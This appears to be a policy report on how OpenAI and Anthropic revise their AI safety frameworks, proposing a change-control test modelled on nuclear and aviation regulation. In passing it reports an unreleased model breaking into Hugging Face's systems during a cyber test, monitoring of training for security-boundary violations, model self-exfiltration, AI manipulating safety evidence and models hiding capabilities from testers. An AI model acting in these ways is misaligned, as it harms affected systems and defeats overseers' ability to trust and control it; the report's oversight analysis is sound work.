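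*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, describes the new version as clearly better than the old one, partly because it addresses models that might act against their developer's intentions while the company is using them internally. But the post also calls the new version "underspecified and totally inadequate" because its sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards will work. If a framework doesn't specify how much assurance is enough, the company can later accept less without revising the text.

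### Astra and the revision that had not appeared

OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards and security controls required for a model that reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified them. The company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models did so.

In August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might be at that level. Around the same time, another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run and many other tasks involving Astra were on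 hold. It wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and that it would revise the framework. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

OpenAI released Astra before it had finished revising its framework. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it rated Astra as Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient under the existing framework, in an announcement that still linked to the April 2025 version. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its *Safety* newsroom page lists nine items between 7 October and 9 November, none of them a new framework. On 18 November,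 the company published a further account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

An outsider could reasonably conclude that OpenAI followed its own rule, or that it wrote a missing standard for safeguards while it was already building the model. The company had written only that it expected to update the framework first, which is not quite a promise. The instruction to halt is firmer, but it applies only until OpenAI has specified the necessary safeguards, and the framework does not state where it must specify them or how demanding they must be. In its September announcement, OpenAI did set out what it thought a Critical model required, which was protection against misuse by people and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. Before then, it had also continued some smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls.

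OpenAI tightened its safeguards considerably during the delay. For example, it now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

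But the company announced these rules in blog posts, so it could later cut the monitoring in half without revising its framework. A reader comparing versions of the framework would not see the change. Boeing had similar freedom over the 737 MAX's operating manual.

### Measuring whether commitments have weakened

Two companies' revisions can't show whether frameworks are getting weaker in general. The most systematic assessment is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The frameworks commonly lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specific capability levels at which development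 would stop.

These figures show how far the frameworks fall short of practice elsewhere, but a low score on one date is not evidence that a company has weakened its commitments. To measure weakening, researchers would need to score successive versions of the same framework on the same criteria, preferably without knowing which version came first.

Even then, a total score could mislead. OpenAI's 2025 revision would probably gain points for clearer roles and more detailed safeguards, and lose some for the clause about rivals. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework would gain points for regular risk reports. If the criteria have roughly equal weight, a framework's score can rise even when the company drops its most important promise. Recording whether each promise was kept, changed or withdrawn would be more useful for judging revisions, because readers could see which ones had gone.

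### Which document is the baseline?

OpenAI and Anthropic each now keep one document for their voluntary policy and another for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European code. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two OpenAI frameworks overlap but differ on several points.

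| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Manipulation | Not covered since April 2025 | Covered, but without settled risk levels |
| Most dangerous cyber capabilities | Halt development until safeguards are specified | Same description, no specific instruction to halt |
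| Who handles a revision | Safety Advisory Group recommends, chief executive or delegate decides | Legal staff oversee the process, and two board bodies see material changes |
| Publishing a revision | No deadline | Changelog and justification within 30 days for material changes |

Each document is stricter in some ways. The legal document covers smaller disasters and has brought back a version of the risk that OpenAI removed from its voluntary policy in 2025, while the voluntary policy contains the instruction to halt. The promise to publish a justification within 30 days applies only to the legal document, so OpenAI could apparently delete the instruction to halt without having to publish one.

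Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets its legal duties through public documents "including its Frontier Compliance Framework". It published its reasons for version 3.0 on the day the new policy took effect, well within California's deadline. But if only the Frontier Compliance Framework counts as its framework under SB 53, the law did not require Anthropic to explain why it ended its commitment to pause.

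Keeping the documents separate is useful because it lets a company promise more than the law requires without risking a fine if it falls short. If every ambitious goal became legally enforceable, a careful company would probably set fewer of them, just as a reactor licensee might leave an extra radiation specialist out of its emergency plan. The drawback is that the company's strongest promises may be the easiest to withdraw.

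For a reactor, a separate document is part of the baseline only if the safety analysis report explicitly incorporates it. OpenAI says its two frameworks together set out its practices, and in the legal framework it refers readers to an appendix of the other for more detail on who approves a model's release. OpenAI does not say whether changing that appendix would count as changing the legal framework.

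## A screening test for revisions to AI safety frameworks

Licensed industries already have rules for most of the questions that a revised AI safety framework raises, such as whether the revision narrows a commitment or makes an evaluation method more lenient. The test below combines those rules. It is this report's own, and no regulator or AI developer has adopted it.

Some published proposals resemble parts of this test. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms that frameworks lack clear mechanisms for regular updates and define dangerous capabilities so loosely that observers could disagree about whether a model has reached them. The paper recommends that developers keep adjusting their frameworks on the basis of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. This would give developers better reasons for revisions, but it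 would not settle which revisions need someone else's consent. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* is closer to the test, since it argues for separating clarifications from broken commitments and for clearly flagging any change important enough to need approval from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### A reference version and a register of commitments

The test starts with a fixed reference version of the framework that someone other than the developer has accepted. The developer checks each revision against both the reference version and the current text, and can't replace the reference version on its own.

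Frameworks are hard to compare because one sentence can contain several promises, and a footnote can limit one of them. The developer would keep a register that splits each commitment into six fields. The table shows these fields for the commitment to an outside review of risk reports in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk report covers a "highly capable" model, and its public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk |
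| Required action | Complete a full review with at least one outside reviewer |
| Scope | Every section of the report, though different reviewers may take different sections |
| Evidence | A private version of the report, with only legally necessary redactions |
| Deadline | Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and the company asks them to comment within 30 days |
| Decision-maker | The company selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust approves them |

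The register must also record how commitments depend on one another. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. If it redefines that threshold, it also changes when outside experts must review its reports, even if the paragraph on outside review stays the same.

Anthropic already keeps something like a register for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the dated wording and target date of each goal the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal was to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, well enough to match or exceed everything that participants in its bug bounty programme could find. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had succeeded, more than two months early.

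The goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons. In the policy, the same plan applies to the company's deployment safeguards in general, although according to a footnote this part of the policy is only an overview. A register linking the two entries would let readers see that the company had completed the narrower version.

### The screen

A revision passes the screen only if it leaves all six fields of every commitment unchanged. Between versions 3.1 and 3.4, Anthropic renamed one risk from "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" but kept the definition word for word, so that change would pass. Shortening a deadline fails the screen just as lengthening it does, because the screen doesn't test whether a revision is an improvement.

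If a clause has two reasonable meanings and a revision picks one, the developer should treat the stricter meaning as the existing commitment. Otherwise the developer could weaken an ambiguous promise and call the change a clarification.

### Eight questions

A revision that fails the screen goes on to the evaluation. If the answer to any of the following questions is yes, the developer may not approve the revision on its own authority.

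| Subject | Question | Rule it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Does the revision raise the capability level that triggers a safeguard? | 10 CFR 50.59, on design limits for reactor barriers |
| Duties | Does it remove a safeguard or turn a duty into an aim? | 10 CFR 50.54(a), on reduced commitments in quality programmes |
| Coverage | Does it narrow the threats, models or activities covered? | 10 CFR 50.54(p), on less effective security plans |
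| Evidence | Does it lengthen the interval between checks or reduce the evidence they require? | 21 CFR 314.70, on removing a test from a drug's specifications |
| Method | Does it adopt a method of evaluation that nobody has shown to be as cautious as the old one? | 10 CFR 50.59, on departures from the described method |
| Oversight | Does it reduce who takes part in a decision or who can see the evidence? | 10 CFR 830.203, on changes to a contractor's own change procedure, and 10 CFR 50.54(a), on the independence of people who check quality |
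| Prohibitions | Does it permit something the reference version forbade? | 10 CFR 50.59, on changes that conflict with technical specifications |
| Total change | Does it do any of these things when added to earlier revisions? | The FDA's rule comparing a device with the version it last cleared, and 14 CFR 21.101, on counting earlier changes to an aircraft |

The questions do not exempt minimal reductions. The NRC could define a minimal increase in radiation dose because it had a calculated dose and a legal limit. Nobody can yet calculate how much risk a developer adds by waiting six months between evaluations instead of three, so a 10% limit would have no clear meaning. The test for nuclear quality programmes avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a change reduces a commitment.

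As the reactor guidelines require, the developer evaluates each change separately unless the changes can't work without one another. It also can't use a gain on one question to offset a loss on another.

The answers lead to three tiers:

1. If the revision passes the screen, the developer records it in a public log.
2. If the revision fails the screen but every answer is no, the developer publishes it with written reasons by the day it takes effect.
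3. If any answer is yes, the developer needs independent approval before the revision takes effect.

Anthropic already does much of what the middle tier requires. It promises to publish each version of its policy by the effective date and to log the differences. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on how the policy has changed since the previous report.

Urgent changes that tighten a framework need a faster route. A developer that discovers a new danger should be able to add a safeguard the same day and publish its reasons later, much as a drug maker can strengthen most warnings before the FDA has reviewed them. It should also be able to give the safeguard an end date. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026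 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A company that wrote such a pause into its framework without an end date would later need approval to resume releases. That requirement would give companies a reason to keep pauses out of their frameworks, or not to pause at all.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's framework is a good one to try the test on because the company keeps old versions online with a log of changes. This also makes its retreats easier to find than those of a company that publishes less. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite and needs separate treatment, so the table covers the main changes in the other revisions up to July 2026. The entries for later versions are based on the assumption that an independent party had accepted 3.0 as the new reference version.

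| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason | Subjects with a "yes" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | The interval for accumulated improvements that triggers a full evaluation rises from three months to six | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones | Evidence | Independent approval |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Drops the promise to define evaluations for the next safety level by the time it develops models at the current one | Capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels | Duties | Independent approval |
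| 2.1 (March 2025) | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards | None | Publish with reasons |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Excludes more insiders from a security standard | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks in question | Coverage | Independent approval |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Changes the baseline for the AI research threshold | To express the original intention more clearly | Method | Independent approval |
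| 3.2 (April 2026) | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None in the log | None | Publish with reasons |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Rewrites the threshold for novel weapons | To track the threat of concern more closely | Trigger | Independent approval |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Adds a second baseline to the AI research threshold | Steady or slowing progress should not count as runaway acceleration | Trigger | Independent approval |
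| 3.4 (July 2026) | Guarantees full risk reports to at least 200 staff, no longer to all with regular clearance | To protect highly sensitive information as the company grows | Oversight | Independent approval |

Of these seven versions, only 3.2 contains no change that would need independent approval. Anthropic described three of the other six (2.1, 2.2 and 3.1) as minor. The test may be too strict, or companies may be poor judges of which changes are minor. The wording of the changes partly supports both explanations.

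### Missed requirements and dropped promises

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it admitted four shortfalls under the old version. For example, it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and evaluations in one area were not designed to show the required safety buffer, which was meant to ensure that a model stayed well short of a dangerous capability even after a sixfold increase in scale. The new version doubled the interval between evaluations and replaced the buffer with informal estimates.

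Anthropic's reasons are plausible. Rushed tests can miss abilities that careful ones would find, and a fourfold increase in a model's effective computing power would still trigger a full evaluation even if the six months were not up. But a three-day overrun is weak evidence for doubling the interval. An independent reviewer might have allowed an extra month, or accepted six months in return for a written list of the more thorough tests.

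Version 2.0 also narrowed what the policy covered. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post comparing the two texts, notes that the old policy aimed at "containment", which included preventing a model from copying itself out of the company's control. The new one dealt only with security against theft. The post acknowledges that the old policy did little about escape at ASL-3, the stricter of the two sets of safeguards then defined, but the change would still count as a yes on the coverage question.

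The promise Anthropic dropped in version 2.1 of its policy was easy to overlook. The company's web page mentioned a new commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but not the older promise this replaced, which was mentioned in the changelog inside the policy. Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and its policy still promised details of the next level's safeguards "in a future update".

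Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic has a defined process for updates and is rigorous about them. That process determines who approves a revision but does not require anyone to record that the company has withdrawn a promise. Anthropic also pointed out that it had defined capability thresholds for the next level, but the original promise had covered evaluations that would warn of an approaching threshold as well.

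### The insiders in a footnote

Anthropic made the change in version 2.2 by rewriting a footnote. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, and it previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all "sophisticated" insiders. An employee counts as sophisticated if they can get even temporary access to systems that process the weights, however little they know about theft. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covers.

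Anthropic argued that people who want to misuse a model to make weapons are more likely to trick it into helping than to steal it, and that few employees would be capable of stealing it. The first argument is a good one when those people are amateurs. But the standard also covers organised criminals, who could bribe one of those few employees or take over their account. Weakening the defence against insiders may therefore also weaken the defence against outsiders.

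The change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, so outsiders had little time to respond. They also couldn't tell whether the company's security would have met the earlier standard. An independent reviewer could have asked whether it did and how many people had the relevant access. If only a few people had access and they were closely monitored, the reviewer might reasonably have agreed to the change.

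### One threshold, looser and stricter

Version 3.3 made the threshold for novel weapons harder to reach in one way and easier in another. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under Version 3.3, the model must be able to replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. But the weapon now only has to be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

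A model could therefore meet the old threshold but not the new one if it gave a team valuable help with an exceptionally destructive weapon and left one essential step to a specialist. The reverse could be true of a model that could replace the specialist entirely, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19.

The newer wording is more precise, and a model's ability to replace a rare specialist may well be a better sign of danger than its ability to give "significant" help. Still, a model must be able to do more before the safeguards apply, so the answer to the question about triggers is yes. Anthropic could have adopted the lower damage threshold immediately and kept the old standard for help while it waited for approval.

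In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's threshold definitions had become more detailed. Detail makes a threshold easier to check, but it can also add conditions that a model must meet before the company has to act.

### Measuring AI research against two baselines

The AI research threshold concerns AI that speeds up its own development. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution has roughly doubled the pace of progress. The second condition is difficult to apply because it requires choosing a baseline pace.

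Version 3.0 referred to the pace of 2018 to 2024. Version 3.1 used the pace Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 requires progress at double both that expected pace and the fastest extended pace Anthropic has observed without such help.

Suppose the average pace from 2018 to 2024 counts as 1. The fastest extended pace without AI's help was 1.2, and Anthropic thinks progress would now have slowed to 0.7 without it. The pace needed to meet each version's threshold would be:

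version 3.0: 2 × 1 = 2

version 3.1: 2 × 0.7 = 1.4

version 3.4: 2 × 1.2 = 2.4

An actual pace of 1.6 would meet version 3.1's threshold but not version 3.4's. The added baseline can raise the required pace but can't lower it. Version 3.4 also requires that continued progress "seems likely to" bring further acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could".

The change in version 3.1 is harder to classify. It lowers the required pace in this example, but would have raised it if Anthropic had expected faster progress than in 2018 to 2024. It also replaced a historical average with an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic told readers that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog. Without evidence that the new baseline was as cautious as the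 old one, the answer to the question about method has to be yes.

Anthropic explained that it designed the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at the same pace. That reasoning is reasonable for runaway growth, but the policy also warns that at this threshold AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the company's safety assessments, and might manipulate the evidence. That danger depends on how much of the work AI does, so it could be serious even if overall progress were steady.

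The new wording took effect on 8 July 2026, when the company's models may already have been close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed it, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling. When the figures are this close, a slightly different baseline can change the result.

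On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The rewording therefore did not keep the company below the threshold for long. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, which still listed version 3.4 as current in early December. Independent approval would matter most at this point, because Anthropic could now escape the duties that come with meeting the threshold, including compulsory outside review of heavily redacted reports, by redefining the threshold again.

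Version 3.4 weakened another check on those reports. The policy relies partly on employees who see the full text to object if the public version leaves out too much, but fewer employees are now guaranteed to see that text. Staff with regular clearance still get a minimally redacted version, and the company has good reason to limit access to its most sensitive information. A reviewer could ask who picks the 200 readers and whether they include people likely to object.

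### Sensible changes would have to wait

The clearest drawback of the test is delay. Six months may be a better interval than three, and a company that waits for permission to make the change keeps running rushed evaluations in the meantime. Some of the other changes in the table could also be sensible.

Approval can still be quick. The reviewer could have a fixed period to respond, such as the 60 days for nuclear quality programmes, although silence should not count as consent for the most serious changes. The reviewer could also accept certain kinds of change in advance at the developer's request, as the FDA does for medical devices. A pre-approved plan might allow longer intervals between tests if the new tests find at least as many dangerous abilities as the old ones in models whose abilities the developer already knows.

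Review would still delay some revisions. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, and a reviewer who took two months over each would have fallen behind. The screening test is worth this delay only if most small edits pass it and the reviewer can deal with simple reductions in days.

### Weakening without a revision

A developer can also weaken its safeguards without changing the text of its framework. It can test its models less thoroughly, interpret a threshold more leniently or use an exception that was there from the start. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the screening test would not apply to those decisions. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, although it had not revised its policy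 to allow this.

A test that compares the texts of successive versions would not detect a company's use of an exception already in its policy. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post giving an Anthropic employee's personal views, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Under a footnote in version 2.2, for example, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and this created a serious risk for the world.

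The best remedy is to treat important interpretations and uses of exceptions as changes. The developer would record each one in the register and answer the eight questions about it. If practice had departed from the text for some time, the developer would have to correct the practice or seek approval for it. The NRC considered a similar approach after Millstone. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures, and the reviewer could also compare a sample of decisions with the register. This comparison would catch documented decisions much more reliably than a gradual loss of effort, which may leave no record.

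### Gains and losses in one revision

Separating changes works well when a company adds a reporting duty and, in the same version, removes an unrelated safeguard. It works less well when the improvement is the reason for the removal, as when a company wants to replace ten weak tests with two much better ones. The answer to the screening question on evidence would be yes because the company would run fewer tests, even if it learned more from them.

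In such a case, the reviewer should consider both parts together. The rule against offsetting only determines who decides, so the reviewer may still conclude that the exchange is worthwhile. But a company could hold back an easy improvement until it needed something to offer in return, so the reviewer should give little credit for a gain that the company could have made separately.

### Complete rewrites

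A rewrite such as version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy can leave almost no sentences that match the previous version and can be compared with it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

The company should have to mark every entry in the old register as kept, changed or withdrawn, and identify any new text that replaces it. Any entry it left out would remain in force. This is practical for a document of about twenty pages. GovAI traced the promise to pause and several procedural duties from the first version through 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2.

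A rewrite that changes the kind of promise in a framework is harder to screen. Anthropic found lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make for its models' safety. A good argument could require more than the old list did, or much less, and nobody can tell which until the company has written one. Aircraft regulators face a similar problem and require a new type certificate when most of the evidence for the old design no longer applies. An AI developer could likewise submit the whole rewritten framework for acceptance as a new reference version, with a worked example of an argument it would consider strong enough.

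### A reason to promise less

The test's most damaging side effect could be that companies write vaguer commitments from the start. If a developer needs permission to withdraw a promise, it has a reason to promise "appropriate testing at regular intervals" instead of a full evaluation every three months. The test could then make revisions look orderly while the frameworks became less useful.

The questions on duties and evidence already cover replacing a specific existing commitment with a vague one. For new commitments, the developer could make trial commitments that lapse on a stated date unless it renews them, so that it can try a demanding safeguard for a year without having to keep it indefinitely. Anthropic's roadmap goals serve some of this purpose, and the company says it will try to avoid making them less ambitious just because it has failed to meet them.

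Trial commitments would not help with a developer whose reference version was vague from the start, because its revisions could pass every comparison with that weak text. At reactors, the NRC's minimum requirements limit this problem. For AI frameworks, the person who accepts the reference version would have to insist on a minimum, at least by refusing any commitment whose six fields the developer can't fill in.

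## Whether change control can work for AI without a licensing regulator

In nuclear power, one regulator accepts the safety basis, sets the test for changes, decides on changes that fail it, inspects changes that licensees approved themselves, and penalises mistakes. Separate bodies could perform these functions. As of the end of 2026, several could do parts of this work for AI safety frameworks, but none has the legal power to do all of it.

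### Five functions and who could perform them

| Function | Who could perform it | Power at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the baseline | EU AI Office, a company's trust, an outside evaluator | The AI Office can challenge a framework but does not approve it. The others have only the powers the company gives them. |
| Setting the test | California's legislature, an industry body | The legislature could define "material modification". An industry body can only recommend a test. |
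| Deciding on changes that fail | A company's board or trust, an outside reviewer | A board can refuse a change. Anthropic's trust can only object, and an outside reviewer would need a contract. |
| Inspecting self-approved changes | EU AI Office, outside auditors | The AI Office can demand documents. Auditors see what the company agrees to show them. |
| Imposing consequences | California's attorney general, European Commission | California can seek up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. |

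No authority has accepted any developer's framework as adequate. The EU has come closest. In August 2025, the Commission and a board of member states' representatives judged the Code of Practice an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act, but they did not assess the frameworks that developers write under it. If a developer falls short, the Commission can evaluate its models, ask it to restrict or withdraw them, and fine it if it refuses.

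The test is the easiest part to supply, because somebody only has to write it. An AI industry body could write the guidance, as the Nuclear Energy Institute did for reactors, but no US authority has a role like the NRC's in endorsing such guidance. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), California's Department of Technology must review each year which developers the law covers, and may recommend updates. The legislature could also ask the department to propose a definition of "material modification".

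Anthropic already has a partial model for deciding on reductions in its framework. GovAI notes that Anthropic's board and its trust must both approve a risk report if the company's decision to proceed rests partly on how little its models add to existing risk. Anthropic could require the same approval for reductions without any new law. But it could later withdraw the trust's power, unless that change needed the trust's consent too.

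Inspection in the United States depends mostly on developers agreeing to it. METR could examine Anthropic's unpublished figures because Anthropic let it. Penalties are limited too, since California's attorney general cannot act against a developer for reducing its safety commitments if the developer properly publishes the change.

### A baseline nobody has accepted

The missing baseline is the most serious problem, because a framework that was weak to begin with could pass every test for reductions.

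*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another version of the SaferAI assessment, gave twelve frameworks a median score of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps like pausing development. A company that "may consider" a pause can decide against one without changing its framework. The researchers scored written commitments, so a company may do better in practice than its score suggests. But a test for reductions would compare the written commitments.

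A baseline can also be specific and wrong. A framework might require a test of biological knowledge that later research shows to be a poor guide to danger. The developer could add a better test at once, but the screening test would require it to keep running the old one until a reviewer agreed to drop it. That would waste some effort, and it could do harm if the old test took up the time of the few people able to run the new one.

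Two existing arrangements control changes to documents whose content no regulator has approved. One is the written procedure that OSHA requires for changes at US chemical plants. An equivalent rule for AI would make developers analyse each revision before adopting it and name who may authorise it. It could also go further than OSHA's rule and make them record why they considered a revision minor. Such a rule would be useful, but a company could still approve a revision that weakened its safety framework. AI also has few published standards as specific as the engineering codes that inspectors can use at chemical plants.

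The voluntary promises that reactor licensees make to the NRC are closer to what an AI framework contains. Like a licensee, an AI developer could keep a list of the promises that others had relied on, and tell those governments, customers or evaluators before withdrawing one. But the NRC can make a licensee's promises binding, and no US authority can do the same with an AI developer's, so the arrangement would depend much more on the developer's reputation.

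These precedents do show that a reviewer can accept a baseline framework as clear enough to compare with later versions without judging it safe enough. An outside evaluator could check for clarity now by confirming that each promise has a trigger, a required action, a deadline and the other fields in the register. Deciding whether the promises are sufficient also means deciding how much risk the public should bear, which no private evaluator has the authority to do. The evaluator would need to say which judgement it had made, or the company might present a clear but inadequate framework as approved.

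### Measurement and speed

AI developers cannot calculate risk the way reactor licensees calculate a radiation dose. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI proposal, Khan (2026) points out that there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Stelling and colleagues add that a model might hide dangerous capabilities from the people testing it.

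The difficulty of measuring AI risk matters little when deciding who should approve a revision, because the screening test needs no risk estimate. It matters much more when the reviewer decides whether to approve the revision, because AI has no equivalent of a radiation dose limit. Two competent reviewers could disagree, and the developer would have reason to look for the more lenient one.

Another objection is that AI changes too fast for outside review. This is a strong argument against a slow approval process for every model, but frameworks change less often. Of the nine changes to Anthropic's framework classified earlier, seven would have needed approval, over the 21 months from October 2024 to July 2026. That is four a year. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so if all of them made reductions at the same rate:

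5 developers × 4 reductions a year = 20 decisions a year

A small group of experts could manage that. The estimate leaves out minor changes and complete rewrites such as Anthropic's version 3.0, and decisions might bunch together before major releases, but volume still doesn't look like the main obstacle.

A late decision on whether a developer may weaken a promise would also do less damage than a regulator's late decision on a product. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release a model if the government's evaluator missed its deadline, so, as Khan observes, the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the evaluator had enough staff. When a developer proposes to weaken a promise, the old promise can stay in force during the review, and the developer can keep releasing models as long as it keeps that promise.

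### Rivals and self-interest

A developer that cannot easily weaken its safeguards may lose ground to one that can. GovAI's researchers think Anthropic is right about this problem. They add that Anthropic also found that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Making promises harder to withdraw could strengthen that incentive.

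A developer could be allowed to cite competition as a ground for seeking approval, but not as a reason to skip it. It would show the reviewer what a rival had released and explain why keeping its own safeguard no longer helped. A reviewer that dealt with several developers could also see the combined effect of their changes, which no single company can do. This matters because several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, as Stelling and colleagues found, so their standards could fall together.

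Shared review would not help against a rival that refused to take part. GovAI argued in early 2026 that if collective action was really the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. That follows from Anthropic's own reasoning, because only a law can bind unwilling competitors.

AI developers, like reactor operators, also have an incentive to classify their own changes as minor. This is easier to catch in AI because the frameworks are public and anyone can compare two versions, whereas hardly anyone outside a nuclear plant can check why an engineer exempted a new valve from full evaluation. Outside readers have found several changes that Anthropic did not highlight. But they are less likely to study a smaller developer's framework as closely, and they cannot see how a company interprets the text.

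### Aviation and nuclear power as models

The two leading US developers have both asked for federal oversight, but they disagree about how much power it should have. According to Khan, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release, but would not let it block them. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed testing modelled on the FAA's, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed.

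Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's plan is that Congress could quickly override state laws, as the plan proposes, while the plan's evaluations and audits rely on methods, definitions and qualified assessors that do not yet exist. She also thinks compulsory audits and evaluations could burden start-ups trying to reach the frontier. Both points apply at least as much to a regime that can block releases, because a regulator that blocks a model must justify its decision.

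In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for enforceable safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies", and for mandatory independent audits. They argued that recent incidents had shown that voluntary transparency was not enough.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more cautious. It warns that governments could entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. It therefore favours laws like SB 53, which let companies design their own safeguards while the government checks their claims, though it says SB 53 should not be the last step. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The argument is a good reason not to fix detailed technical standards yet, but a weaker reason to let companies withdraw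 promises without notice, since they chose those promises themselves.

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from high-risk industries, but they acknowledge that those industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, whereas some AI harms could be irreversible. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act before an accident, but an AI regulator would start without the long operating record that helped the NRC and the FAA decide which changes were safe to leave to firms.

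### Proposals for new laws

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The break-in at Hugging Face had not triggered the law's disclosure rules. The proposed changes address a gap in the law, but they would not limit how developers revise their safety frameworks.

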